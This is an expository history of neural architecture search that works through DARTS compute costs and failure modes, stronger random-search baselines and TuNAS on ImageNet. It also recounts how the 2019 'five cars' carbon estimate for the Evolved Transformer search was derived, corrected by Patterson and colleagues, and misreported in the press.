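Here are the CIFAR-10 results that Liu and colleagues compared, all with cutout:

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS, as published | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, best of eight runs | 4 | 2.91% |
| Random search, best of 24 networks | 4 | 3.29% ± 0.15 |
| DARTS, first order | 1.5 | 3.00% ± 0.14 |
| DARTS, second order | 4 | 2.76% ± 0.09 |

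The reported DARTS search times cover four runs from different random starting points, so a single second-order search takes about a day on a GTX 1080 Ti. Liu and colleagues note in a caption that these times exclude choosing among the four resulting cells and training the final network. Choosing a cell means training each one for 100 epochs, which takes 1 GPU-day in total, and training the final network for 600 epochs takes another 1.5. Producing one trained network therefore takes 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 GPU-days. The published error is an average over ten trainings of the final network, which would bring the total to about 20 GPU-days.

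A rough energy estimate follows if the card drew 250 watts throughout, its commonly quoted rated power:

6.5 GPU-days × 24 hours × 250 watts = 39 kWh

This figure is an estimate, not a measurement, and covers only the graphics card. A PUE of 1.59 would raise it to 62 kWh. Without that adjustment, it is about 3,000 times smaller than the 126 MWh that the same kind of estimate gives for Zoph and Le's search.

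Later tables report the compute used by DARTS carelessly. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2021) lists first-order DARTS at 0.4 GPU-days with an error of 3.00%. The compute seems to be for one search, while the error seems to be from the best of four.

### Searching with a small network, training a big one

Blending operations uses more memory because every edge computes all eight at once, so the search network has to be small enough to fit on one GPU. DARTS searches with 8 cells and 16 channels (the number of feature maps in the early layers), then trains a final network with 20 cells and 36 channels. The search is therefore a proxy task, and a cell that suits the small, blended network may not suit the larger one, which has a single operation per edge.

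Liu and colleagues tried searching with 20 cells. This doubled the compute needed for the search and gave an error of 2.88% ± 0.09, slightly worse than with 8 cells. The result doesn't show that the depth gap is harmless, because they had to cut the channels from 16 to 6 to fit the deeper network into memory, which widened the gap in channel count between the search network and the final one.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 32 random DARTS architectures at two depths, 8 and 20 cells, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, and some architectures moved by up to 18 places out of 32. They conclude that the depth gap is real. But when they trained 32 architectures twice at the same depth, changing only the random seed, the correlation was even lower, at 0.48, which means that about a quarter of all pairs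 swapped order. Most of the reshuffling they attribute to depth could therefore be noise between training runs.

### When DARTS picks bad cells

A search method that uses little compute is useful only if it also works on problems it was not tuned for. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS with its original settings on four reduced versions of its search space and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). One space allowed only a 3×3 convolution or a skip connection on each edge. Three of the four were strict subsets of the original space, so they should have been easier to search.

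DARTS did badly on all four search spaces. In the first three, it filled the cells with skip connections, which have no weights and so learn nothing. The fourth offered a choice between a convolution and random noise, and on CIFAR-10 DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in the normal cell. The resulting network had a test error of 7.20%.

Zela and colleagues trained every architecture in a space of only 81, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best architecture, then drifted away from it around epoch 40 of 50, while the search network's validation error kept improving. Watching validation error, the usual way to decide when to stop training, would not have caught the problem.

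Their explanation is based on how sharply the validation loss curves around the chosen α. Rounding a blend to single operations moves α, which changes the loss little where it is flat but can raise it a lot where it curves sharply. Zela and colleagues measured this curvature in the direction where it is greatest, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to α. Across 24 architectures in one of the spaces, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the final test error. Searches that ended in flat regions never lost much accuracy when DARTS rounded the result.

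They propose several remedies:

- Early stopping tracks the eigenvalue, halts the search when it has grown by more than a third within five epochs, and returns the architecture from before the jump. It lowered the average error in all twelve combinations of space and dataset. In the noise space on CIFAR-10 the error fell from 6.95% to 4.17%.
- Stronger regularisation makes it harder for the search network to fit its training images, for example by penalising large weights or hiding parts of the input. In one space this lowered the search network's validation accuracy from about 87% to 79%, while the final networks' test accuracy rose from between 94.4% and 96.2% to about 96.9%.
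- RobustDARTS, the version they recommend, runs the search four times with four different strengths of regularisation and picks the best cell after a short training run of each.

RobustDARTS runs four searches, the same number as the original DARTS recipe. Compared with a single search, it adds three searches and the selection step. Wang and colleagues list it at 1.6 GPU-days, four times their figure for one DARTS run. The early-stopping version can end sooner, but it has to compute the Hessian during the search.

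RobustDARTS with the weight penalty beat plain DARTS in eleven of the twelve combinations of search space and dataset, and beat a random search that also shares weights in eight. On CIFAR-100, the random search was better in three of the four spaces. On the full original search space, RobustDARTS had about the same error as DARTS on CIFAR-10 (2.95% against 2.91%), the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed and tuned DARTS, but it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01%.

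Wang and colleagues blame the rounding rule itself, which assumes that the operation with the largest share contributes most. They tested this assumption by fixing an edge to each operation in turn and training the rest of the network until it recovered. In the space with only convolutions and skip connections, DARTS gave the skip connection the larger share on 12 of 14 edges, but on half of the edges the network did better with the convolution.

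They also have an argument for why skip connections win. All the edges in a DARTS cell seem to be estimating roughly the same feature map, and a skip connection passes on an estimate that earlier edges have already refined. A single convolution produces a rougher estimate. To combine two independent estimates with the least error, you weight each by the other's variance:

share of skip = Var(conv error) / [Var(conv error) + Var(skip error)]

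If the convolution's error has three times the variance of the skip connection's, the skip connection should get 75%. As the search network improves, the shares should increasingly favour skip connections, which Wang and colleagues also observed. These shares make sense for the blended network, but they are useless for choosing which operation to keep, because a skip connection is useful only when convolutions around it refine the estimate.

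Their alternative takes the trained search network, deletes each operation on an edge in turn and keeps the one whose removal lowers validation accuracy most. The network then trains for five more epochs to recover before the method moves to the next edge. Applied to ordinary DARTS search networks, this cut the average CIFAR-10 error from 3.00% to 2.61% and took 0.8 GPU-days in total, against 0.4 for the search alone. Retraining with the old rule gave 2.85%. In the noise space the error fell from 7.20% to 2.64%, but the 7.20% comes from Zela and colleagues, so the size of that gain depends on both groups having trained final networks of the same size.

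The two explanations don't really conflict, since in both the damage occurs during rounding. Wang and colleagues add that a search network that seems to have failed can still contain a good architecture.

### A stronger random search

Early comparisons with random search sampled very few architectures. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with 24 random architectures. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search in the same search spaces as DARTS, with the same kind of engineering and roughly the same budget.

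One of their two versions of random search adds early stopping, using an algorithm called ASHA. Every architecture gets one epoch of training, the best quarter get four times as much, the best quarter of those get four times as much again, and so on up to 300 epochs. They examined more than 700 CIFAR-10 architectures this way in 9 GPU-days on P100 cards.

The other is random search with weight sharing, which is ENAS without the controller, so nothing in the search learns which architectures are good. For each batch of images, the program draws a random architecture and updates the shared weights that architecture uses. Afterwards it draws thousands more architectures at random, scores them with the shared weights and keeps the best.

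| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | Total cost (GPU-days) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, as run by Liu and colleagues | 3.29% ± 0.15 | 4 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% ± 0.13 | 9 | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% ± 0.08 | 9.7 | 55.5 |
| DARTS, second order, published | 2.76% ± 0.09 | 5 | 55.7 |
| DARTS, second order, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% ± 0.12 | 10 | 55.9 |

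DARTS still beat random search on CIFAR-10, but most of its half-point margin was gone. On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing did slightly better than DARTS. None of the searched cells matched the 54.4 scored there by a hand-designed network with a better output layer.

DARTS and random search both used about twice as much compute in Li and Talwalkar's comparison as in the original DARTS accounting, because they trained the four finalists for 600 epochs instead of 100. The longer training changed which cell was chosen. In their rerun of DARTS, the cell that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last of the four after 600, and the eventual winner had been third.

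Their own headline result also needs some discounting. Five more runs of random search with weight sharing gave errors from 2.86% to 3.00%, so the 2.85% was the best of six, and the average was 2.92%. On Penn Treebank, a second run gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. They also tried five settings of the method before arriving at the good one, and the four trials with the settings inherited from DARTS averaged 3.45%. The reported 9.7 GPU-days leave out this tuning, and the table's figures for search (2.7) and selection (6) add up to only 8.7. By their account of the CIFAR-10 experiments, they scored candidates with the shared weights on the test set, and they also compared the finalists by test error. Both uses of the test set would make the results look a little better than they are.

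Li and Talwalkar also examined the reproducibility of twelve papers that had proposed new search methods since 2018 at three leading machine learning conferences. Half had released their search code. None had released the random seeds, so nobody could repeat any of the twelve exactly from search to final result. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the published ENAS score on Penn Treebank even by training the published architecture with the published code. Their experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

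### How narrow the DARTS space is

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10, using the usual DARTS recipe. The average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%.

The published DARTS architecture has an accuracy of 97.24%, about one standard deviation above the average for random architectures. If the accuracies are normally distributed, nearly one random architecture in five would do as well. The random-search baseline in the DARTS paper was probably too weak. Its best of 24 architectures had an error of 3.29%, worse than the 2.97% that Yang and colleagues found on average for random architectures without any selection. The two groups used different code, so the comparison is loose.

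Even the choice of operations has little effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues replaced the well-chosen DARTS operations with a deliberately poor set that included plain 11×11 convolutions, trained 56 random architectures and found accuracies only 0.18 percentage points lower. Most of the accuracy comes from the fixed skeleton that people designed, with its stacked cells and two inputs per node.

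Their main experiment covered eight search methods, including DARTS and ENAS, on five datasets. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used small collections of sports scenes, indoor scenes and flowers. For each method they trained eight architectures that it had found and eight random ones from its own search space, with identical training, and computed the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched − accuracy of random) / accuracy of random

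This comparison removes any advantage a method owes to a better search space or training recipe. On CIFAR-10 the eight methods scored between −0.48 and 0.74. DARTS scored 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and between −0.13 and 0.25 on the other datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures were worse on average than random ones. Only P-DARTS, a later variant of DARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets.

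Yang and colleagues compared each method with the average random architecture, which is easier to beat than random search because random search keeps the best architecture it samples. However, they also kept the settings that each method's inventors had tuned on CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the failures on other datasets. None of the methods' papers reported how long that tuning took.

Training tricks mattered much more than the choice of architecture. The accuracy of the same eight random DARTS architectures differed by more than 3 percentage points between the plainest and the most elaborate training recipe, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. One of those random architectures reached 98.15% with the full recipe, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. A paper that introduces a new search method together with a better training recipe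 can easily attribute its improvement to the wrong one.

### The reply: larger spaces and ImageNet

Bender and colleagues, including DARTS first author Hanxiao Liu, answered the critics in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020). They accepted that gains over random search had often been modest, but pointed out that most of the negative results came from small datasets and heavily restricted search spaces.

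Their own method, TuNAS, is closer to ENAS than to DARTS. A REINFORCE controller samples one architecture at a time from shared weights, and the reward combines accuracy with the time the network needs to process an image. They tested it on ImageNet in three search spaces, repeated each search five times, and compared it with a random search that trained 50 networks of similar speed for 90 epochs each and kept the best. This gave random search two to three times as much compute. The test accuracies, after a full training run of the winners, were:

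| Search space | Number of architectures | Random search, 50 networks | TuNAS | Best earlier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10^21 | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10^28 | 73.2% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| MobileNetV3-like | 10^43 | 73.5% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Even with 250 networks, which took at least eight times the compute of one TuNAS search, random search was still 0.7 to 1.7 points behind on validation images. This is because accuracy varies more within these spaces. The standard deviation across single random networks was 0.8 points in the smallest space and 1.7 in the largest, compared with 0.23 in the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, though some of that difference comes from ImageNet being a harder task. Searching can therefore improve accuracy much more in these spaces, and a random network is much more likely to be bad.

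This is good evidence that weight sharing can be useful, and I think it settles the narrow question of whether the method ever clearly beats plain random search. But the random search had no early stopping, which Li and Talwalkar had shown helps a lot, and it did not share weights, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the shared weights from that of the controller. TuNAS also did little more than match the best earlier networks in each space. Bender and colleagues found that their training settings alone raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, an older hand-designed network, by 1.3 points over the published figure, so they suspect that some gains credited to earlier searches came from better tuning.

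They also point out that search papers tend to omit the compute used by repeated searches. With the reward formulas from earlier work, hitting a target speed usually took about seven searches with different settings, while their new formula needs only one.

Whether weight sharing helps in a given search space depends on which architectures the shared weights overrate. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) compared shared-weight scores with true accuracies in several spaces. In one, the scores overestimated architectures with residual connections (a form of skip connection), which were in fact the better ones, so the search did well. In another, the scores were too high for a cluster of mostly poor architectures, and early in the search weight sharing did worse than random search. Finding out in advance which case applies requires training a fair number of architectures separately, which is the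 computation that weight sharing is meant to avoid.

Learning α brought DARTS little benefit in tests by Wang and colleagues. They trained a DARTS search network with every α fixed at zero, so that all the operations kept equal shares, and then applied their deletion test. In the standard DARTS space the error was 2.87%, compared with 2.61% when the search also learned α. In the four spaces where DARTS had failed, the two versions performed about equally well. On NAS-Bench-201, a separate benchmark that lists every architecture's accuracy, learning α and rounding in the usual way gave an error of 45.7%. Replacing the rounding with the deletion test reduced the error to 11.89%, and also keeping α fixed at zero reduced it to 6.20%.

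## 2019 to 2021: The "five cars" carbon estimate and its correction

By 2019 a researcher with one graphics card could run an architecture search in a few days, but the search that made the field notorious was much bigger. Google ran it in December 2018 to improve a translation model. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that it had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Journalists reported this as the emissions from training one AI model. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, including the three people who had run the search, recalculated the figure as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate.

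### The search for the Evolved Transformer

The Transformer is a 2017 network design for text, based mainly on attention, a calculation that weighs how relevant each word in a passage is to each of the others. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an evolutionary search to look for a better version. Its search space, adapted from NASNet's, has six blocks in the encoder cell, which processes the source sentence, and eight in the decoder cell, which produces the translation. This gives about 7 × 10^115 possible designs.

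The method was close to the one that produced AmoebaNet, with a population of 100 designs and samples of 30. But the program drew a second sample and removed its worst design, rather than removing the oldest design in the population. A design's score was its perplexity on held-out English-German translations after training on 4.5 million sentence pairs.

So and colleagues put the original Transformer into the starting population. In smaller test searches that started from the Transformer, the best design reached an average perplexity of 4.50, better than the Transformer's 4.75. In test searches that started from random designs, the best design averaged 5.23, worse than the Transformer.

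Compute was the main obstacle. A training step is one adjustment of the weights after the network has processed one batch of text, and a Transformer of the standard "base" size needs 300,000 steps to reach its best performance. That takes 10 hours on one TPU v2, the chip that the search used. The team tried using part of the data and stopping training very early, but neither shortcut predicted the full result well enough. They settled on a system of hurdles:

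1. The first 5,000 candidates each trained for 60,000 steps. The average score of the population at that point became the first hurdle.
2. Each of the next 5,000 also trained for 60,000 steps, and any that beat the hurdle got 60,000 more. The average score of the longest-trained designs in the population became the second hurdle.
3. In the last 5,000, a candidate that beat both hurdles got another 120,000 steps, for a total of 240,000.

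The search ran on 270 chips and trained about 15,000 candidates for a total of 979 million steps. It stopped more than 13,000 of them after 60,000 steps each. The first 60,000 steps of every candidate added up to about 900 million, and training the rest for longer took only about 79 million more. Training every candidate for 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion.

Finally, the team trained the 20 best designs for the full 300,000 steps and named the winner the Evolved Transformer. A large version of it set a record BLEU score of 29.8 on the English-German test, 0.1 above the previous best. A smaller version matched the large version of the original Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

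### How the 2019 estimate worked

Strubell and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to show other language researchers how much money and energy it takes to train their models. They trained several well-known models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and sampled the power draw of the GPUs, CPUs and memory. They multiplied the total power draw by the full training times reported in the models' original papers, and by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58, the average for data centres in 2018. They converted the energy to emissions at the US average of 0.954 lb of CO2e per kWh.

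They could not rerun the search, so they scaled up from one model. The 2017 Transformer (Big) had trained for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs. Their measurements implied a total draw of 1,515.43 watts for such a machine. The rest is multiplication:

979,000,000 steps ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours on eight P100s

274,120 hours × 1,515.43 watts × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 = 656,347 kWh

656,347 kWh × 0.954 = 626,155 lb

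They put the lifetime emissions of an average car, fuel included, at 126,000 lb. Their estimate of 626,155 lb is 4.97 times that, and equals the emissions from training Transformer (Big) from start to finish 3,263 times, at 192 lb each time.

### The row with no energy figure

The same table has a second row for the search, which lists 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2. Strubell and colleagues calculated this from the 10 hours that a base-size model needs for 300,000 steps. The calculation actually gives 32,633 hours, which matches the dollar costs in the row, so the printed figure has one wrong digit. The 2021 correction used almost exactly the same running time. But the row gives no figures for power, energy or emissions, because Google had not published how much power its chips drew.

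The two rows describe the same search and cannot both be right. Eight GPUs running for 274,120 hours use about 2.19 million GPU-hours, which would make one TPU v2 as fast as 67 P100s. Patterson and colleagues later measured it as 4.3 times faster than a P100 on Transformer (Big). The discrepancy arises because the GPU row uses the big Transformer on eight processors, while the TPU row uses the base one on a single chip.

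The same mismatch affects the cost estimates. The search would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million in rented computing according to the GPU row, and $44,000 to $147,000 according to the TPU row. Strubell and colleagues used the TPU row when they criticised spending about $150,000 for a gain of 0.1 BLEU, but their only carbon estimate was in the GPU row.

Most of the error came from one missing number, the TPU's power draw. Patterson and colleagues measured it at 208 watts per chip for the search on a TPU v2. With that figure, even assuming the average PUE and the average US grid, the TPU row would have given about 10,700 kWh and 4.6 tonnes of CO2e, within a factor of 1.5 of the corrected result.

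### Where the factor of 18.7 comes from

The larger of the correction's two parts is that the search did less computation than Strubell and colleagues had estimated, because its candidate models were smaller than they had assumed.

The search used Transformer (Base), not Transformer (Big), which takes about 2.33 times as long per step. On eight P100s, the base model takes 12 hours for 100,000 steps, or 0.00012 hours per step, and the big model takes 84 hours for 300,000 steps, or 0.00028 hours per step.

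The search also used smaller batches, of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than the 32,768 that the 2019 estimate assumed. Each step therefore needed an eighth of the computation, and because the number of steps stayed the same, one P100 could do the work instead of eight. Together the two differences give a factor of 2.33 × 8 = 18.7.

Patterson and colleagues kept everything else from the 2019 method, including its 0.2855 lb of CO2e per GPU-hour, and recalculated:

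1 GPU × 979,000,000 steps × 0.00012 hours × 0.2855 lb = 33,544 lb, or 15.2 tonnes

They describe the small model and small batch as a proxy task, and blame the overestimate on a misunderstanding about proxies. The misunderstanding was reasonable, because So and colleagues wrote that they "could not find a proxy task that gave adequate signal" and presented their method as a way to search directly on the full translation task. They meant that they had not cut the data or relied on very short runs, but an outside reader could easily conclude that the search also used a full-size model and batch.

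### From 15.2 tonnes to 3.2

The remaining part of the correction replaces average conditions with those at Google. The search ran on TPU v2 chips in a data centre in Georgia with a PUE of 1.10, on a grid that emitted 0.431 kg of CO2e per kWh that month. The calculation for the actual conditions is:

6.8 days × 24 hours × 200 chips × 208 watts × 1.10 ÷ 1,000 = 7,468 kWh, or 7.5 MWh

7,468 kWh × 0.431 = 3,219 kg, or 3.2 tonnes

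The three versions compare like this, with the energy in the middle column worked out from the same inputs:

| | 2019 estimate | Correct workload, average US conditions | Correct workload, Google's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | P100 | P100 | TPU v2 |
| Processor-hours | 2,192,960 | 117,480 | 32,640 |
| Watts per processor | 189 | 189 | 208 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Energy (MWh) | 656 | 35 | 7.5 |
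| CO2e (tonnes) | 284 | 15.2 | 3.2 |

Google's chips and data centre account for a factor of about 4.7, which Patterson and colleagues round to 5. Multiplying 4.7 by 18.7 gives 88. Most of the 4.7 comes from the chip, which did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy, and the data centre's better PUE adds a factor of 1.4. The grid made almost no difference, because Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the US average.

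By the corrected estimate, the search emitted about as much as three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back, or 6% of a car's lifetime emissions. Zoph and Le's 2016 search used about 17 times as much energy, based on a rough estimate of 126 MWh for its graphics cards alone.

### How solid the correction is

Google employees wrote most of the correction to a figure that had embarrassed Google, so it matters which parts an outsider can check. The factor of 18.7 can be checked from published numbers. The 2019 search paper gives the step count, model size and batch size, and the original Transformer paper gives the P100 training times. The remaining factor of 4.7 depends on Google's own power measurement and its figures for one data centre. Without that second factor, the estimate would still fall from 284 tonnes to 15.

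The 3.2 tonnes is also an estimate. The calculation assumes 200 chips running for 6.8 days, but So and colleagues report using 270 chips for the main search and 200 by default for their other searches. That gives 32,640 chip-hours, almost identical to the step count multiplied by 10 hours per 300,000 steps, so the running time appears to have been calculated from the step count rather than taken from a log. The estimate would be off if the average candidate trained faster or slower than the base Transformer, but no plausible error of that kind comes near a factor of 88.

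Both estimates cover the main search only. Before launching it, the team compared six versions of their method, running each three times. Five of the six versions used about 6.6 billion training steps in total, nearly seven times as many as the main search. At the same speed and power, in the same data centre, those steps would have used about 50 MWh and emitted about 22 tonnes. The final training of the 20 best designs adds less than 1% to the main search. A reasonable starting estimate for the whole research project's emissions is therefore about 25 tonnes, still less than a tenth of the 2019 figure.

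### What the 2019 paper got right

Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on common hardware in an average US data centre, and stated those assumptions. The fair comparison is therefore with 15.2 tonnes, which makes their estimate 18.7 times too high. The factor of 88 also includes the advantage of Google's chips and data centres, which they never claimed to model and couldn't have measured.

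Even the factor of 18.7 may slightly overstate the error. The 2019 estimate assumed that a P100 drew 189 watts, including its share of the computer's power, which was too low. Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts across several jobs, including this search. At that power, the search on P100s under average conditions would have emitted about 22 tonnes, making the 2019 estimate 13 times too high.

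Because of the same low power figure, the 2019 paper also underestimated the energy used by ordinary training runs. It gives 201 kWh for one run of Transformer (Big), while the later measurement gives 316 kWh. Patterson and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. They counted everything in the rack, including network switches and power supplies, and the two groups ran different code on different host computers. The Nvidia tool used in 2019 may also have sampled the power too rarely.

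They agreed that the details needed to avoid the larger error were spread across several subsections of the search paper, and they took this as an argument for publishing energy use alongside results. The model size is in the section on hurdles, the batch size in the section on datasets, the number of chips per candidate in the section on search settings, and the step count in the results. They also thanked Emma Strubell, who had suggested that they add data on five large language models. The same group later called the faulty estimates understandable, because outsiders had no access to Google's internal information (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*).

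### How a search became "training one model"

The figure was 88 times too high as an estimate of a search, and much further off as an estimate of training one model. The 2019 paper made it easy to read the figure as the emissions from training one model. Its opening table lists Transformer (Big) at 192 lb under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", and the next line, "w/ neural architecture search", at 626,155 lb. A reader who did not know that the search covered thousands of networks could think the last line described an especially thorough way of training one.

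*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces how the number spread. One of the 2019 authors tweeted the table, people shared the tweet widely, and then the press picked up the number. Strubell is also a co-author of the 2025 paper.

MIT Technology Review (2019) ran the story in June under a headline comparing the emissions of "a single AI model" with those of five cars. The article first gave 626,000 lb as what "the process" of training common large models can emit. It qualified this several paragraphs later, explaining that architecture search had very high costs for little benefit, and that without it the highest-emitting model in the study, BERT, emitted about 1,400 lb.

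Other outlets dropped the search altogether:

- New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* put the footprint of "training a single AI" at up to 284 tonnes.
- Vice's *Yes, AI Has a Carbon Footprint* correctly gave a much smaller figure for an off-the-shelf model, then attributed the 626,000 lb to the training of "a different AI model".
- MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint*, from the university's own magazine in 2020, attributed the figure to training "a large deep-learning model".
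- An article in The Conversation in December 2020 repeated the claim while covering Google's removal of an AI ethics researcher, whose disputed paper had listed carbon emissions among the risks of language models.

A few people in the industry objected early to the headlines about the 2019 paper. In Weights & Biases' *Deep Learning and Climate Change*, the founder of a company that sells tools for tracking training runs called the paper "thoughtful and measured" but the headlines misleading. He singled out one article that gave 626,000 lb as the emissions of average, off-the-shelf software.

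### The same mistake in research papers

Researchers made the mistake too. By 2022, more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study for the emissions of machine learning, according to Patterson and colleagues. Some of them mistook the search for a training run and reported that training the Evolved Transformer took over 2 million GPU-hours, cost millions of dollars and emitted as much carbon as five cars. Training the medium-sized version, which is as accurate as Transformer (Big), actually takes 120 TPU-hours, or about 15 hours on eight chips, and costs about $40.

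The group puts the emissions of that training run at 2.4 kg, which makes the claim 120,000 times too high. This comparison favors Google, because the 2.4 kg is a net figure, calculated after subtracting the clean electricity that the company buys on the same grid in the same hour. The run used 30 kWh, and at the Iowa grid's average of 0.478 kg per kWh it emitted 14.3 kg, which makes the claim about 20,000 times too high. The factor of 88 is unaffected, because the net and gross figures were the same in Georgia.

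The accounting also affects how a search compares with a training run. In the slides *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, Patterson (2022) says that the search emitted about 1,000 times as much carbon as training the model it found. The search used about 250 times as much energy (7,468 kWh versus 30 kWh). The emissions ratio compares a search on Georgia's grid with a training run in Iowa after the clean-power deduction.

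Google ran this search once, but anyone can train the resulting design as often as they like. Patterson and colleagues compare the search to using a supercomputer to improve the design of an LED bulb. Nobody would add the simulation's total emissions to the footprint of each bulb. They also calculate that one later model saved more emissions than the search had caused.

Patterson and colleagues trace a 2021 prediction in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* to the same faulty estimate. The prediction was that training a sufficiently accurate image-recognition model would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. In the slides, Patterson complains that there is no good way to correct faulty numbers in a published paper, and suggests that researchers check such results with the original team before publishing.

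### Five cars after the correction

The correction did not reach most people who had heard the claim. More than two and a half years later, Fortune (2023) still reported that training a single model can emit over 284 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025 and found that 9% of 100 articles repeated the five-cars claim. Most of those articles were about the energy used to answer questions, so the share could well be higher among articles about training.

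Strubell later argued, as a co-author of that study, that the 2019 estimate was reasonable for its purpose and that readers took it out of context. The study says that the original paper was written for specialists who would have understood its scope, that it also reported a training run that emitted only 26 lb, and that few organisations can afford a search on that scale. This defence addresses the press misreading but not the calculation. The 2025 study repeats the 284 tonnes, with its assumptions about average hardware and electricity, and doesn't mention there that the estimate assumed a far larger workload than the search used. Elsewhere, it cites the 2021 correction for its figures on other models.

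The study also points out that emissions from training runs have since grown past the 2019 estimate, which the correction tends to obscure. Google reported 1,247.61 tonnes for its Gemma family of language models, over four times the 2019 estimate. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, just over 40 times the estimate and more than 3,500 times what the Evolved Transformer search actually emitted. Both totals cover several models, but the largest Llama model alone accounts for 8,930 tonnes, about 31 times the estimate.

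The claim that training one model can emit as much as five cars was therefore false for the model that inspired it, but it became true of others within about a year. Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, nearly twice the 284 tonnes in the original estimate. The claim still describes a typical model poorly. Luccioni and colleagues list eleven examples of training emissions, ranging from 0.3 to 8,930 tonnes, and seven are below 284 tonnes.

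Strubell and colleagues had asked for papers to report training time and how much tuning a model needs, and Patterson and colleagues had asked for energy and emissions as well. Developers disclosed more for a few years. Among the 754 notable models that Luccioni and colleagues examined, the share whose developers directly reported energy or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By the first quarter of 2025, most developers of notable models were again releasing too little for outsiders even to estimate energy use or emissions.

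## 2021 to 2022: Tests of whether an architecture carries over to a new task

A search is much more useful if the architecture it finds also works on other datasets. The NASNet team had moved a cell from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet with good results. In 2018, Liu and colleagues moved an image cell and a language cell found by DARTS to new datasets, and only the image cell did well. From 2020, several groups tested transfer on a larger scale by training hundreds or thousands of networks on more than one task and comparing their rankings on each.

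### What happened to the DARTS cells

For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues built a 14-cell network from the cells they had found on CIFAR-10 and trained all its weights from scratch. They kept it under 600 million multiply-adds per image, a limit meant for phones. Its top-1 error was 26.7%, compared with 26.3% for the hand-designed ShuffleNet and 26.0% for NASNet-A, whose search had used 500 times as many GPU-days. Training on ImageNet took 12 GPU-days, three times as many as the search, so reusing the cells saved a smaller share of the total than it had for NASNet.

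Yang and colleagues later found that random architectures from the DARTS space do nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as the searched ones, and Liu and colleagues did not train any random architectures on ImageNet. The good result may come more from the hand-designed skeleton than from the cell, so it is weaker evidence for the search than it appears.

Liu and colleagues searched for the language cell on the Penn Treebank, where it reached a perplexity of 55.7 and beat a well-tuned LSTM at 58.8. When they trained it on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text, it did worse than the LSTM, scoring 69.6 against 66.0. The best hand-designed network reached 63.3, though part of its lead came from a better output layer that other cells could also use.

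Liu and colleagues suggested that the Penn Treebank was too small to search on and that searching directly on the target dataset could avoid the problem. They had also kept most of the Penn Treebank training settings for WikiText-2, which may have hurt the cell's performance.

### Rank correlation

One cell moved to one dataset is a single data point. A better test is to train many architectures on both datasets and check whether they finish in the same order. Here is a made-up example with five architectures:

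| Architecture | Accuracy on dataset 1 | Rank | Accuracy on dataset 2 | Rank | Difference in rank, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 72% | 3 | 2 |
| B | 94% | 2 | 74% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 93% | 3 | 73% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 90% | 4 | 68% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 85% | 5 | 60% | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the squared differences in rank. For n architectures without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

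Kendall's tau instead compares the order within each pair. Of the ten pairs, eight are in the same order on both datasets and two (A with B, and A with C) swap, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. On either measure, −1 means the two rankings are in opposite order, and a value near 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

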